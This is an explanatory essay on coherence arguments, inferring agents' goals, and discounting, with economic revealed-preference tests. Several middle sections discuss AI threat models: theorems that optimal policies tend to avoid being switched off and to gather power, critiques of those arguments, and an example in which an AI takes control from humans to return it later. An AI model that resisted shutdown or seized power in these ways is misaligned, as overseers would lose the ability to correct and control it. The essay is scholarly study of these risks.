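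### Agents and interpreters

The American philosopher David Lewis asked what makes it true that someone has one desire rather than another. Behavior alone can't settle this, since many combinations of beliefs and desires fit the same behavior. In "New Work for a Theory of Universals" (1983), he argued that the correct interpretation of a person should fit her behavior, meaning that her actions serve the desires it assigns her, given the beliefs it assigns her. Where possible, the contents of those beliefs and desires should also be *eligible*, meaning that they pick out natural categories rather than gerrymandered ones.

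One of Lewis's examples is a basic desire for a long life. We could instead interpret someone as wanting a long life unless she was born on a Monday, in which case she wants to live for an even number of weeks. Even if both interpretations fit everything she does, she has the first desire and not the second. For Lewis, eligibility helps determine what people want and is not just a rule of thumb for guessing it.

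Suppose a man seems to care equally about every day and has never planned beyond 2040. His behavior fits just as well with a schedule that weights all days equally up to 2040 but gives no weight to Tuesdays after that. Lewis's principle favors equal weights throughout. If he later books painful operations for Tuesdays in 2041 and turns down milder ones on Wednesdays, equal weights no longer fit his behavior, and the interpreter should give them up.

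Broome's requirements concern what people should prefer, whereas Lewis's principle concerns which preferences an interpreter should attribute to them. Lewis's principle can therefore hold even if there is nothing wrong with having strange preferences. Similarly, no norm requires planets to move in ellipses, but an astronomer whose data fit an ellipse shouldn't propose an orbit that follows the ellipse until next March and then turns a corner. Street may be right that a man who is indifferent to his future Tuesdays makes no mistake. An observer would still be wrong to attribute that indifference to a man just because his only two operations took place on Tuesdays, since the surgeon may work only on that day.

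A norm of rationality would give an observer only limited help, because people break such norms. Even if someone proved that every rational person discounts exponentially, the observer couldn't assume that a particular woman does, since she might be one of the many people who buy gym memberships and don't use them.

Lewis's principle depends on some categories being more natural than others. Lewis thought that the world settles which ones are. Those who disagree need some other reason to treat "on a Tuesday" as less eligible than "within a week", and the answer may vary from case to case. A farmer whose local market opens only on Tuesdays has good reason to plan around them. (Later attempts to measure goal-directedness replace naturalness with numerical measures of simplicity.)

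Fit and eligibility rule out different explanations from Armstrong and Mindermann's list. The interpretation that a woman wants exactly what she does, whatever that is, fits her behavior perfectly, but eligibility counts against it because the desire is gerrymandered. Eligibility doesn't rule out the interpretation that she wants to be ill and plans terribly, since illness is about as natural a category as health, but fit does, because her actions don't serve that desire. However, if fit counts heavily enough to exclude that interpretation, an interpreter will also be slow to recognize people who really do plan badly.

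## What follows if the goal must concern later outcomes?

Lewis's principle favors natural goals but doesn't list them. A more definite restriction limits what a goal can be about. In *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, Wentworth and Lorell (2024) consider agents that care only about the state of the world at some final date. They prove that some policies then maximize only utility functions that value every final state equally.

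In this setting, the current state and the agent's action fully determine the next state. The agent gets no reward along the way, only a value u for the state it ends in. This amounts to a discount schedule with all its weight on the last date. That weight multiplies every final value equally, so exponential discounters, hyperbolic discounters and people who don't discount make the same choices. Once the final date is fixed, a rationalizer can adjust only the values of the final states.

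### The theorem

Suppose a robot can move from any room of a house to any other in one step, and its goal can concern only where it is at midnight. Its policy is to stay where it is, as a rock would. If it starts in the kitchen, it ends there, although it could have gone to the study, so the policy is optimal only if the kitchen is worth at least as much as the study. If it starts in the study, it stays there too, so the study must be worth at least as much as the kitchen. The same reasoning applies to every pair of rooms, so they must all have the same value.

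The general proof turns each choice into an inequality.

1. For each state and date, find the final state that the policy leads to.
2. Suppose the policy moves to state A when it could have moved to B, and that it leads from A to the final state a and from B to the final state b. If the policy is optimal, u(a) ≥ u(b). Otherwise the agent could do better by moving to B and following the policy from there.
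3. If the inequalities run in a circle, such as u(a) ≥ u(b) ≥ u(c) ≥ u(a), all the final states in the circle must have the same value.
4. If such circles connect all the final states, only uniform values make the policy optimal.
5. If they don't, put the connected final states into groups. The remaining inequalities can't form a circle, because a circle would have merged the groups. We can therefore rank the groups and give higher values to those with a higher rank. No single change of move then improves the result, which is enough to make a policy optimal when there is a last date.

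A policy therefore fails exactly when its choices connect every final state in this way. A circle that connects only some of them isn't enough. An earlier post, *Coherence of Caches and Agents* (Wentworth, 2024), describes a system that swaps a cookie for a carrot, a carrot for a pizza and a pizza for a cookie, when it could have kept what it had. The three foods must then have equal value, but the system might still care about something else.

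The theorem also extends to policies that are only nearly optimal. If staying put always comes within a small amount ε of the best possible result, the values of the rooms can differ by at most ε.

### How many policies fail?

With n rooms, a policy that ignores the date assigns a next room to each room the robot might be in, so there are nⁿ such policies. The robot can reach any room on its last move, so a policy is optimal if its last move always leads to one of the best rooms. If a policy never sends the robot to some room, such as the cellar, we can make the policy optimal by giving that room a value of 0 and every other room a value of 1. This method fails only for the n! policies that are permutations, meaning they send the robot to each room from exactly one room.

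If we require one room to be strictly better than all the others, a policy passes only if it sends the robot to that room from every room. Only n policies do this.

| Rooms | Policies | Fail if values need only be non-uniform | Pass if one room must be strictly best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2 (50%) | 2 (50%) |
| 3 | 27 | 6 (22%) | 3 (11%) |
| 5 | 3,125 | 120 (3.8%) | 5 (0.16%) |
| 10 | 10 billion | 3,628,800 (0.036%) | 10 (0.0000001%) |

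With ten rooms, more than 99.96 percent of policies pass the weaker test. Most of them look aimless, but an observer can explain any policy that avoids the cellar by supposing that the robot's only goal is not to be there at midnight. The stronger test excludes all but ten policies. So nearly all the exclusions come from requiring a strict preference, which is an extra assumption about the agent and not a consequence of the theorem.

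*Coherence of Caches and Agents* considers excluding ties in a different way, by requiring an agent to choose at random between equally good options. An agent that never randomizes then has no ties. But this rule excludes some sensible behavior. If a robot's goal is to be in the kitchen at midnight and it has several moves left, it can go anywhere first, so all its moves except the last are ties. A robot that goes straight to the kitchen and waits there breaks the rule.

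### Acting at a distance

Wentworth and Lorell offer the theorem in reply to people who dismiss coherence because every policy maximizes some utility function. They agree that this is true if the agent can receive a reward at every step, but they think behavior that fits only such rewards is short-sighted. An agent that makes and carries out long-term plans must act as if it valued outcomes long after its present decision, and coherence then limits what it can do.

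They compare this to an electric field. A physicist who could place charges everywhere could produce any field, but far fewer patterns are possible in empty space. Similarly, even if a goal includes some rewards at intermediate dates, the theorem still restricts behavior in the long stretches between them.

However, a distant goal restricts early behavior only to the extent that the agent can't make up for early moves later. In the house where every room connects to every other, a goal for midnight constrains only the last move before midnight, and the robot can do anything before that. If instead ten rooms are in a row, the robot can stay or move to a neighboring room at each step, and room 10 is strictly best, then a robot in room 1 with nine moves left has to move toward room 10 every time, but with 20 moves left it can waste 11.

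### Worlds where no state recurs

In the comments on Wentworth and Lorell's post, Steve Byrnes pointed out that the theorem excludes nothing if the agent always starts in the same state and its possible paths never meet again after they separate. Only one path then leads to each final state, so every path is the best way to reach the state where it ends.

Entire policies pass as well, even if we require strict preferences. We can tell from each final state which path led to it, so we can set the state's value to minus the number of times that path departed from the policy. From any point, following the policy adds no departures, while doing anything else adds at least one. This is Shah's construction with the reward given only at the end. The robot that always switches between two rooms fails the theorem's test, but it passes if a camera records its moves and the recording counts as part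 of the final state.

The real world may be like this, because the basic laws of physics preserve information, so different pasts lead to different presents, if only in the motion of air molecules. Byrnes concedes that a preference for never telling a lie is therefore technically equivalent to some absurdly complicated preference about molecules in 2050. But he considers this irrelevant, because as far as anyone can measure, many different paths lead to the same state. Someone who cares only about what is written in a ledger in 2050 can do as she likes for 25 years and then alter the ledger. If nobody could alter it, Byrnes would say she really cares about the path, and that the ledger is just a way of giving her that preference.

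A reply to Byrnes noted that the theorem assumes the agent can observe the whole state, which no real agent can do at the level of molecules. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that their proof fails when the agent is uncertain about the current state.

Another participant objected that "far away" goals are as easy to invent as any others, because for any system we can describe the distant future in a way that gives the highest score to whatever the system brings about. One reply was that physical limits rule out most of the strange descriptions this would require, but the participants didn't agree on how many would remain. As with Broome's traveler Maurice, the test rules out behavior only after someone has decided which differences between outcomes count.

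### Caring about the path

An agent might also care about what happens on the way, like Ngo's traveler if he enjoys round trips. Byrnes (2021), in *Consequentialism & corrigibility*, discusses an AI that wants many paperclips to exist but also wants humans to remain in control. The second preference can't be reduced to a ranking of states in the distant future, because an AI that wanted only for humans to end up in control could take control from them now and return it much later. Byrnes therefore suggests an AI that scores each plan against both preferences and chooses one that does well on both. This AI could still make long-term plans, though Byrnes accepts that it would produce fewer paperclips than one that cared only about paperclips. How to make an AI reliably learn a concept like "humans remain in control" is still an open problem.

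Such an agent can fail the theorem's test without being short-sighted. Byrnes made this point in a comment on *Coherence of Caches and Agents*, using the example of Bob, who wants to get out of debt eventually but also wants to always act with honor.

Suppose a building has a front door and a side door, and both lead to rooms A and B. Room A contains a prize worth 5 to a visitor, and room B contains one worth 4. She also likes walking straight ahead, which is worth 3 to her. Room A is straight ahead from the front door, so from there she chooses A, for a total of 8 instead of 4. Room B is straight ahead from the side door, so from there she chooses B, for 7 instead of 5. An observer who assumes that she cares only about which room she ends up in has to conclude that she values the two rooms equally. In fact she prefers A's prize, and her choices are consistent with each other.

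### Patience and the search for power

As Shah argued, a utility function over whole histories gives no reason to expect a machine to gather resources or resist being switched off. Goals about states can support such predictions, and the discount factor then matters again.

Suppose a robot can either switch itself off for good or walk through a hall into one of nine rooms, where it must stay. We know nothing about its goal, so we give each of these 11 states a reward drawn at random between 0 and 1. Multiplying all values by 1 − γ, switching off is worth the reward of the off state, and going on is worth

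(1 − γ)·(reward of the hall) + γ·(highest reward among the nine rooms)

The hall's reward is 0.5 on average, and the highest of nine random rewards is 0.9 on average. The chance that switching off is better is therefore

1 − [0.5·(1 − γ) + 0.9·γ] = 0.5 − 0.4γ

A robot that optimizes only for the next step switches itself off half the time. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the chance is 14 percent. As γ approaches 1, it falls to 10 percent, because the off state is then one of ten places the robot can end up.

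Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, prove more general results that don't assume any particular distribution of rewards. They take a reward function, consider every way of rearranging its rewards among the states, and count how many favor each action. They say that "most" reward functions favor one action over another if, for every starting reward function, at least as many rearrangements favor the first action as favor the second.

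One of their theorems, which holds for every γ, states that most reward functions favor keeping more options open, provided that the larger set of options contains an exact copy of the smaller one, including its timing. In the example, switching off keeps the robot in a single state from the next step onward. Going on includes no matching option, because the robot has to pass through the hall first. If it could also stay in the hall forever, there would be a match, and the theorem would apply to patient and impatient robots alike.

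Turner and colleagues note that this condition is hard to satisfy. Their more widely applicable theorem is about agents that maximize average reward in the long run, which corresponds to γ = 1. Such an agent ignores temporary rewards, so only the places where it can end up matter, and the hall makes no difference. Since being switched off is usually a single state with no way out, the best policy under most reward functions avoids it. In Pac-Man, for example, the best policy under most reward functions avoids running straight into a ghost, even though most of these functions have nothing to do with the game's score.

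The case where γ is high but below 1 is less clear. Turner and colleagues define an agent's power in a state as the reward per step it can expect from then on if it acts optimally, averaged over possible reward functions. Power changes smoothly with γ, so an action that leads to strictly more power at γ = 1 also does so when γ is close enough to 1. Turner and colleagues leave it to future work to connect how often an action is optimal at γ = 1 with how often it is optimal just below 1. They also conjecture that very patient agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

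Patience can also change which states give an agent power. In one example, two rooms each have two spots, but in the left room the robot can stay at only one of them. With random rewards between 0 and 1, the robot's power at that spot is about 0.67 when γ is near 0, the same as in the right room. It falls to 0.58 as γ approaches 1, because being unable to stay at the other spot limits a patient robot's reward more. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), suggests that impatient agents may tend to gather short-term power and patient ones long-term power.

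These predictions depend on limiting goals to states. Suppose a machine presses a red or a green button at each of ten steps, and pressing red first switches it off, so that later presses do nothing. Half of the 1,024 possible sequences of presses begin with red, so if the machine's goal can be any ranking of sequences, a random goal is as likely to favor switching off as not. If its goal concerns only results, and the 512 sequences that begin with green all have different results, switching off is one of 513 results, and a random goal has about a 0.2 percent chance of ranking it highest.

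### Do random goals predict real agents?

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that we can learn much about real machines from such counts. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he proposes replacing the off state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that an agent can never leave and where it can do only harmless things, such as counting sheep. If the robot with nine rooms could instead enter a Dreamland with 81 places to stay, a very patient robot with random rewards would go there 90 percent of the time.

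Thorstad argues that if we trust that prediction, we could make machines safe by telling them about Dreamland. If we think a clever machine would regard all its states as much the same, then counting states doesn't show what it will do, including whether it will avoid being switched off. As with the camera in the two rooms, the result depends on how finely we divide the states.

Thorstad also objects that we can't predict how an agent will behave by rearranging its rewards. An agent that values being switched off at 3 and everything else at 2 or less will switch itself off, whatever it would have done with its rewards rearranged. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some rearrangements may be more likely in practice than others. A forecast about real machines therefore needs evidence about which goals their makers are likely to give them. Thorstad adds that even if a machine avoids being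 switched off, it won't necessarily try to take power from humanity.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, drops discounting. An agent makes a finite series of choices, with chance events along the way, and cares only about the final outcome, as in the toy theorem. Tarsney assumes that the agent maximizes expected utility and that we know almost nothing about its goal. Every outcome is equally likely to be the one it wants, and no goal is ruled out in advance, but the probability that it values all outcomes equally is zero.

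On these assumptions, an agent is more likely than not to choose an option that leaves open everything the alternative does and more. If the option expands what the agent can bring about in every direction, as extra money or energy might, the agent is practically certain to choose it, and may even give something up or take a risk to get it. But most real choices close off some possibilities while opening others, and Tarsney proves that no measure of power can predict which option is more likely in every such case.

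Suppose there are ten possible outcomes and an agent has two options. The first lets it rule out one outcome of its choice and makes the other nine equally likely. The second lets it raise the chance of one outcome of its choice to 1/4, leaving 1/12 for each of the rest. An agent that is happy with everything except one outcome prefers the first option, which is certain to satisfy it, while the second gives it only an 11/12 chance. An agent that wants one particular outcome prefers the second option, which gives it a 1/4 chance instead of 1/9. We can't say which option offers more useful power without knowing how easily the agent is satisfied.

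This problem disappears if an agent can get absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No option can be better than that for an agent that cares only about outcomes, and nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. Tarsney therefore thinks we can use the argument to predict more about a machine with a real chance of such power than about one with strong rivals, for which seeking power is risky and requires sacrifices. A machine might also dislike the act of seeking power, whatever its outcome, and then even absolute power might not tempt it. Tarsney suggests that if we know nothing about a machine's preferences, we should consider this dislike no more likely than a liking for power.

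## When can human choices refute a theory of discounting?

Tarsney assumes that we know almost nothing about what an agent wants. Economists who study people often have more evidence, because they can observe the same person making many choices at known prices. They can use a *revealed-preference test* to check whether any utility function of a given form makes all those choices optimal. If none does, the theory is false of that person, whatever her tastes and however patient she is.

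Suppose a woman repeatedly divides money between a payment today and a payment in five weeks, at different interest rates. If she discounts exponentially and her reward function u has diminishing returns, then for every payment x that she chooses to receive at date t,

γᵗ·u′(x) = λ·p

Here u′(x) is the reward from a little extra money on top of x, p is the price of money at that date, and λ is how much she values an extra dollar in that budget. At 25 percent interest, a dollar today costs $1.25 of the later payment. The researcher sees x and p. A computer looks for a value of γ, a λ for each budget and a u′ for each amount that satisfy every equation, with u′ never rising as x grows. Taking logarithms turns the products into sums, so this is a linear programming problem, and the computer can determine whether a solution exists. Echenique, Imai and Saito (2020), in *Testable Implications of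 Models of Intertemporal Choice*, derive tests like this for exponential discounting and several looser theories.

### From any utility function to exponential discounting

The loosest theory allows any utility function over whole streams of payments, as long as more money is better. Its test is the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference, or GARP. If the woman takes stream A when she could have had B, then A must be at least as good for her as B. Her choices violate GARP if she takes B from another budget in which A would have cost less, or if they form a longer cycle of the same kind.

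A stricter theory is time-separable utility, in which the value of a payment at one date doesn't depend on payments at other dates. Suppose a person has $20 and earns no interest, and she keeps $8 today and receives $12 later. When she has $16 and can earn 25 percent interest, she keeps $10 and receives $7.50 later. These choices satisfy GARP, because she couldn't afford $8 today and $12 later on the second budget, but they violate time-separable utility with diminishing returns. She has more today and less later in the second case, so an extra dollar today should be worth less to her, relative to one later, than in the first case, where the two were worth the same. Yet keeping $10 at 25 percent interest implies that an extra dollar today is worth 25 percent more to her than one later.

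The next step requires the same reward function at every date but still allows any discount schedule. Suppose a person with $20 and 25 percent interest keeps $12 and receives $10 later. With $8 and no interest, she keeps $3 and receives $5 later. The first choice means today's weight is at least 1.25 times the later one, since she takes more today even though a dollar today costs her $1.25 later. The second means today's weight is no higher than the later one, since she takes less today at equal prices. No discount schedule fits both choices, although time-separable utility with a different reward function at each date does.

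| Theory | What it adds to the forbidden choices |
|---|---|
| Any utility over streams | Circles of revealed preference |
| Time-separable utility | Taking more today and less later when money today becomes relatively more expensive |
| Any discount schedule | Choices that need two different weights for the same date |
| Weights that never rise | Choices that need a higher weight on a later date |
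| Quasi-hyperbolic, with β at most 1 | Treating equal waits differently when both start in the future |
| Exponential | Treating equal waits differently when one starts today |

One choice from one budget cannot violate time separability, so a researcher needs several budgets to test it. *Revealed time preference* (Dziewulski, 2018) gives exact conditions for data in which people instead compare single rewards at different dates.

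### What exponential discounting adds to GARP

Household surveys record many goods but usually only one purchase of each per period. Browning (1989), in *A Nonparametric Test of the Life-Cycle Rational Expectations Hypothesis*, found the condition that such data must satisfy if a household doesn't discount, has the same tastes throughout, and can borrow and save freely. Such a household, like the woman who spread $10 over three days, must find a dollar of spending, in today's money, equally useful in every period.

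*Robust Inference on Discount Factors* (Gauthier, 2021) extends the condition to any γ up to 1 and gives an example that passes GARP but fails the condition. Suppose a shopper buys bread and cheese in three months, with all prices in today's money.

| Month | Prices of bread and cheese | Units bought | Cost of first basket | Cost of second basket | Cost of third basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
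| First | $1, $1 | 4, 3 | $7 | $3 | $9 |
| Second | $2, $5 | 1, 2 | $23 | $12 | $36 |
| Third | $4, $2 | 3, 6 | $22 | $8 | $24 |

In the third month the shopper could have afforded either of the other baskets, and in the first month she could have afforded the second basket. She therefore seems to like the third basket best and the second least. Her choices don't form a circle, so GARP holds.

Suppose she doesn't discount. In the first month, the third basket would have cost $2 more than the one she bought, so it is worth at most $2 more to her than the first. In the second month, the first basket would have cost $11 more than the one she bought, so it is worth at most $11 more than the second. The third basket is therefore worth at most $13 more than the second. But in the third month she paid $16 more for the third basket than the second would have cost, so it must be worth at least $16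 more. A γ below 1 widens the gap, because the upper limit rises from 13 to 2 + 11/γ, while the lower limit rises by more, from 16 to 16/γ².

These purchases satisfy GARP because, under GARP, the usefulness of a dollar can vary from month to month. If a dollar is twice as useful in the second month, the first basket can be worth up to $22 more than the second, and the contradiction disappears. A calendar schedule of 1, 0.5, 1 has this effect because she then spends in the second month only on things that bring twice as much reward per dollar. With one basket per date, some calendar schedule fits whenever GARP holds. Exponential discounting is more restrictive only because a single γ must set every weight.

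Browning found that postwar data for the UK, the US and Canada all violated the condition, though long sub-periods satisfied it. The data were national totals, which can violate the condition even if every household satisfies it.

Gauthier studied two years of supermarket checkout records for 494 individual households, covering 375 goods. No household fitted exponential discounting exactly. Gauthier measured each household's failure by the share of its spending that it appeared to waste. The average was about 20 percent for exponential discounting but only 4.5 percent for GARP, so most of the failure came from what exponential discounting requires beyond GARP.

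However, the records contain shelf prices, and shoppers with coupons pay less. Gauthier therefore allowed for errors in the prices with a standard deviation of 15 percent, and ruled out households that appeared to waste more than 15 percent of their spending. With this allowance, 144 of the 494 households fitted exponential discounting. Their discount factors were well below those economists usually assume. The allowance also makes the test easier for random shoppers to pass, so the 144 are good evidence for exponential discounting only if few random shoppers would pass.

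### Dividing money between two dates

Experiments avoid the problem of unknown prices. In 2012 James Andreoni and Charles Sprenger published an experiment in which 97 people each made 45 choices about how to divide 100 tokens between a sooner and a later payment. The sooner payment came that day, in 7 days or in 35 days, and the later one came 35, 70 or 98 days after that. Leandro Carvalho, Stephan Meier and Stephanie Wang later asked 1,060 American adults to divide $500 in a similar way, 12 times each, at interest rates from 0 to 3 percent.

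Echenique and colleagues tested everyone in both experiments. The table shows the percentage of people whose choices fitted each theory exactly.

| Theory | Andreoni and Sprenger | Carvalho and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 29.9 | 21.0 |
| Quasi-hyperbolic, any β | 29.9 | 22.2 |
| Weights that never rise | 39.2 | 27.8 |
| Any discount schedule | 42.3 | 29.9 |
| Time-separable utility | 51.6 | 43.3 |

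The table omits GARP because no choices could have violated it. For any pair of dates, one budget always contained the other, so no one could reveal a circular preference.

In the first experiment, even a completely free discount schedule fitted only 12 more people than exponential discounting did. Of the 68 people who failed the exponential test there, 58 made some choices that implied they didn't discount at all, such as taking more later for no interest, and others that made sense only if they did, such as taking more today at 25 percent interest. Among those who failed even time-separable utility, 36 of 47 people in the first experiment and all 601 in the second had at least one violation like the $8 and $12 example.

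Quasi-hyperbolic discounting, which economists often propose when exponential discounting fails, accounted for the choices of no additional people in the first experiment and 12 more in the second. Six of those 12 were biased toward the future. This doesn't show that present bias is rare, because 24 of the 29 people who passed the exponential test in the first experiment took all their money later whenever waiting earned interest. Anyone who does this passes automatically, since a person with linear reward and a γ of 1 would make the same choices.

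To see what else the test might miss, Echenique and colleagues simulated 10,200 quasi-hyperbolic agents, all biased toward the present or the future, facing Andreoni and Sprenger's budgets. About a quarter passed the exponential test, and 68 percent passed when they had to allocate whole tokens, as the real subjects did. The subjects in both experiments also committed to the payments in advance, so their choices don't show whether they would have changed their minds.

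The tests may also be too strict for people who make small mistakes. In another simulation, exponential discounters chose a sooner payment with a random error of about 10 cents, and only 17 percent passed. With errors of about 50 cents, none did. Real choices typically differed by about $6 from the predictions of a single model fitted to all the subjects, though that gap includes differences in taste between people as well as mistakes. A 70 percent failure rate therefore refutes the claim that these people discount exponentially without error, which is a stronger claim than most economists would make.

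### Does patience depend on the amount?

All the discounting theories in the table assume that the weight on a date is the same for small and large rewards. Ericson and Noor (2015), in *Delay Functions as the Foundation of Time Preference*, tested this with a sample of Americans and rewards between $50 and $100. They kept the two amounts fixed and asked how long a wait would make the larger reward only as good as the smaller one, whereas most researchers ask how much money next month is as good as $50 now. Their method measures how people discount without assuming how much better $100 is than $50.

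Suppose $50 today is as good as $100 in 10 weeks. If the $50 comes a week later, an exponential discounter will accept exactly one extra week's wait for the $100. A hyperbolic discounter will accept 1 + kb extra weeks, where b is the original wait of 10 weeks. If someone accepts two extra weeks, k is 0.1. Now suppose $80 today is as good as $100 in 4 weeks. With the same k, someone who gets the $80 a week later should accept 1.4 extra weeks for the $100. If they accept 1.8, hyperbolic discounting can fit these choices only if k differs for each amount.

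When Ericson and Noor assumed that the amount of money made no difference to how people discount it, more than half the people in their analysis looked like exponential discounters. But they rejected that assumption for 68 percent of the people when they tested it, and only 18 percent were best described by a model that made it. Someone's choices about $50 may therefore be a poor guide to how she saves for retirement.

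The result is about money, which people needn't spend when they receive it. Someone who can borrow and save elsewhere might pick whichever payment is worth more at her own interest rate. But if that rate is the same for $50 and $100, she should still pass the test, so Ericson and Noor conclude that most of these people at least don't discount income exponentially. They favor a model in which people are more patient for larger rewards. It resembles Noor and Takeoka's model, where the weights also depend on the amount, but it restricts how the weights change with time.

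### How much is a pass worth?

Since some tests are almost impossible to fail, a pass rate means little by itself. In 1987 Stephen Bronars proposed generating random choices from the same budgets and counting how many pass. Echenique and colleagues generated 10,000 sets of random choices for Andreoni and Sprenger's budgets, and none fitted any of the three theories they tested: exponential, quasi-hyperbolic and time-separable. They got the same result when they assembled each set from the real choices of different people. So the 29.9 percent who passed the exponential test were not just lucky, though random choice is a weak alternative to test any theory against.

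In 1991 the economist Reinhard Selten combined the two figures into an index, the share of people who pass minus the share of all possible data that would pass. Suppose a researcher asks people to choose between $100 now and a larger amount in a week, once each for $102, $105, $110 and $120. She then asks the same four questions with both dates moved four weeks later. There are 2⁸, or 256, ways to answer the eight questions.

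In each set of four choices, a person who prefers more money will wait only if the later amount is large enough, so there are five possible patterns per set, from never waiting to always waiting. A free delay schedule allows all 25 combinations of patterns across the two sets. Decreasing impatience allows 15, because the person can't wait less often in the second set than in the first. Exponential discounting allows 5, because the pattern must be the same in both sets. The pass rates in the table are invented.

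| Theory | Answers allowed | Share of all answers | People who pass | Selten's index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 5 | 2.0% | 40% | 0.38 |
| Decreasing impatience | 15 | 5.9% | 62% | 0.56 |
| Any delay schedule | 25 | 9.8% | 65% | 0.55 |
| Anything at all | 256 | 100% | 100% | 0 |

Of the three discounting theories, the free schedule fits the most people, but it scores slightly lower on the index than decreasing impatience. This is because it fits an extra 3 percent of people but allows an extra 3.9 percent of the possible answers. Timothy Beatty and Ian Crawford used the index in 2011 to reassess GARP with data on Spanish households, and argued that it could radically change how well economic theory appears to perform.

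The index is less useful for Andreoni and Sprenger's experiment. Random choices never passed, so the index is about equal to the pass rate and favors the most permissive theory. It also doesn't distinguish a theory that most possible data narrowly violate from one that they violate badly.

Fudenberg, Gao and Liang (2020), in *How Flexible is that Functional Form?*, measure how closely a theory can fit made-up data. They generate random data that satisfy a few sensible rules, such as preferring more money to less. For each data set, they divide the error of the best-fitting version of the theory by the error of a simple benchmark. If the benchmark's error is 10 and the theory's is 2, the ratio is 0.2. The average ratio is the theory's *restrictiveness*. By this measure, a theory that allows any discount schedule and uses logarithmic reward scores 0 on single spending paths, because each path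 has a schedule that fits it exactly.

They applied the measure to prospect theory, a popular account of how people judge risks, using data on how much money people considered equivalent to each of 25 lotteries. With three adjustable numbers, the theory achieved 95 percent of the possible improvement over the benchmark. But its restrictiveness was only 0.29, meaning that it also achieved 71 percent on random data. A version with two adjustable numbers achieved 91 percent on the real data, with a restrictiveness of 0.49. Adding the third number therefore improved accuracy slightly but made the theory much more flexible.

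For these scores, the researcher can still choose the theory's parameter values after seeing the data. Einsiedler (2026), in *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories*, instead draws them from the range that earlier studies reported. On lotteries with gains, prospect theory then achieved 64 percent of the possible improvement, compared with 97 percent when Einsiedler fitted it to the data. On lotteries with losses, it did worse than the benchmark. Economists could apply the same method to discounting by fixing a range for γ or k before looking at anyone's choices.

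### Milk addiction

In "A Theory of Rational Addiction" (1988), the economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy tried to explain addiction as the plan of a consistent exponential discounter. In their model, a smoker's reward depends on how much she smokes now and on a stock of past smoking, which grows with each cigarette and fades over time. A larger stock makes her worse off but raises the value of the next cigarette to her. She knows all this when she starts. Surprisingly, the theory predicts that news of a future tax increase should make her smoke less today, so that she will crave cigarettes less when they cost more.

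Becker, Murphy and Michael Grossman later turned the theory into an equation that economists could fit to sales data. In simplified form, it is

c(t) = θ·c(t − 1) + γθ·c(t + 1) − b·p(t)

where c is consumption, p is the price, and θ and b are constants. A positive θ indicates addiction. A positive weight on next year's consumption indicates that people look ahead, and dividing it by the weight on last year's gives γ.

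In 2004 Christopher Auld and Paul Grootendorst fitted the standard model to goods that nobody thinks are addictive, and milk, eggs and oranges all appeared to be rationally addictive. This can happen when sales drift slowly for reasons unrelated to addiction. Suppose each year's milk sales depend on the past only through the year before, with a correlation of 0.9. The best prediction of this year's sales from last year's and next year's then gives each a weight of 0.9/(1 + 0.9²), or about 0.5. An economist using the equation would conclude that milk drinkers are strongly addicted and perfectly patient, with a γ of 1.

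Economists usually try to avoid this problem by using data on past and future prices. But Auld and Grootendorst's simulations showed that the standard approach tends to find rational addiction whenever sales are strongly correlated over time. Milk sales also fit the equation, so a good fit for cigarette sales is weak evidence for the theory.

Even purchases that do depend on one another can have more than one explanation. *Testing for Intertemporal Nonseparability* (Crawford and Polisson, 2013) compares habit formation, in which past consumption affects present enjoyment, with anticipation, in which future consumption does. It proves that any finite record of prices, interest rates and one person's purchases fits a general model of habits exactly when it fits a general model of anticipation. If coffee yesterday makes coffee today more enjoyable, we can count the extra enjoyment today as habit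 or, after adjusting for one day's discounting, yesterday as anticipation. The two models can be distinguished only under further assumptions, such as Becker and Murphy's stock of past consumption, which nobody can observe directly.

In "Taking Absurd Theories Seriously" (2004), the economist Ole Rogeberg argued that theories of rational addiction rest on wildly inaccurate assumptions, that their supporters justify these assumptions with convenient stories, and that no evidence could refute the theories. He also objected to their use in judging what is good for people. If a smoker is carrying out the best plan for her whole life, a tax that makes her quit will leave her worse off, even if it was meant to help her. We can't establish that she is following such a plan by fitting an equation to her purchases, because the equation would fit just as well if she regretted every cigarette.

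## How can goal-directedness be measured in artificial agents?

Economists can judge a flexible theory by how much random data it would also fit. Computer scientists more often judge an explanation by its length. Suppose a robot makes 100 moves in a maze, and each time it can try to go north, south, east or west. Recording each move takes two bits, or two yes-or-no answers, so the whole path takes 200 bits.

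Suppose a robot in a maze of 4,096 squares makes 100 moves along the only shortest route to the square with a charger. Anyone who has a map and knows that the robot takes the shortest route to that square can work out every move. This explanation takes 12 bits to name the square, plus a fixed number of bits to define "takes the shortest route". The goal helps explain the robot's behavior because stating it takes fewer bits than listing the moves.

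Shah's utility function, which gives 1 to whatever the robot does, has to list the moves, so it also takes 200 bits to describe. An unrestricted discount schedule can encode the path in the same way. When the robot in two rooms could have negative weights, the sign of each weight recorded one move. Stating 100 separate weights to two decimal places takes about 660 bits, more than the path itself. An exponential schedule takes only about 7 bits, because γ has about 100 possible values at that precision.

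A goal rarely fixes every move, and we have to add the cost of whatever it leaves open. In an open field, a robot heading for a charger 50 squares north and 50 squares east can take its steps in about 10²⁹ different orders, so recording its actual route takes another 96 bits. Mistakes cost extra too. If the robot in the maze makes 10 wrong moves in 100, it takes about 60 bits to say when it went wrong and which way it went. In both cases the goal still saves many bits. (Length takes the place of Lewis's naturalness here, though as Armstrong and Mindermann showed, it can't separate what an agent wants from how badly it plans.)

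### Agents and devices

The philosopher Daniel Dennett observed that we predict a falling stone from physics, but an animal or a chess computer from what it seems to want. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn this into a competition between two kinds of explanation. A device is a rule that maps inputs to outputs. An agent is a goal together with a tendency to take the best action for it. In the most general version, an explanation that takes ℓ bits to state gets a starting weight of 2^(−ℓ), so longer explanations count for less. Let M_d be the weighted average probability that the devices give to the observed behavior, and M_g the same for the agents. If both kinds are equally likely at the start, then

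P(agent | behavior) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

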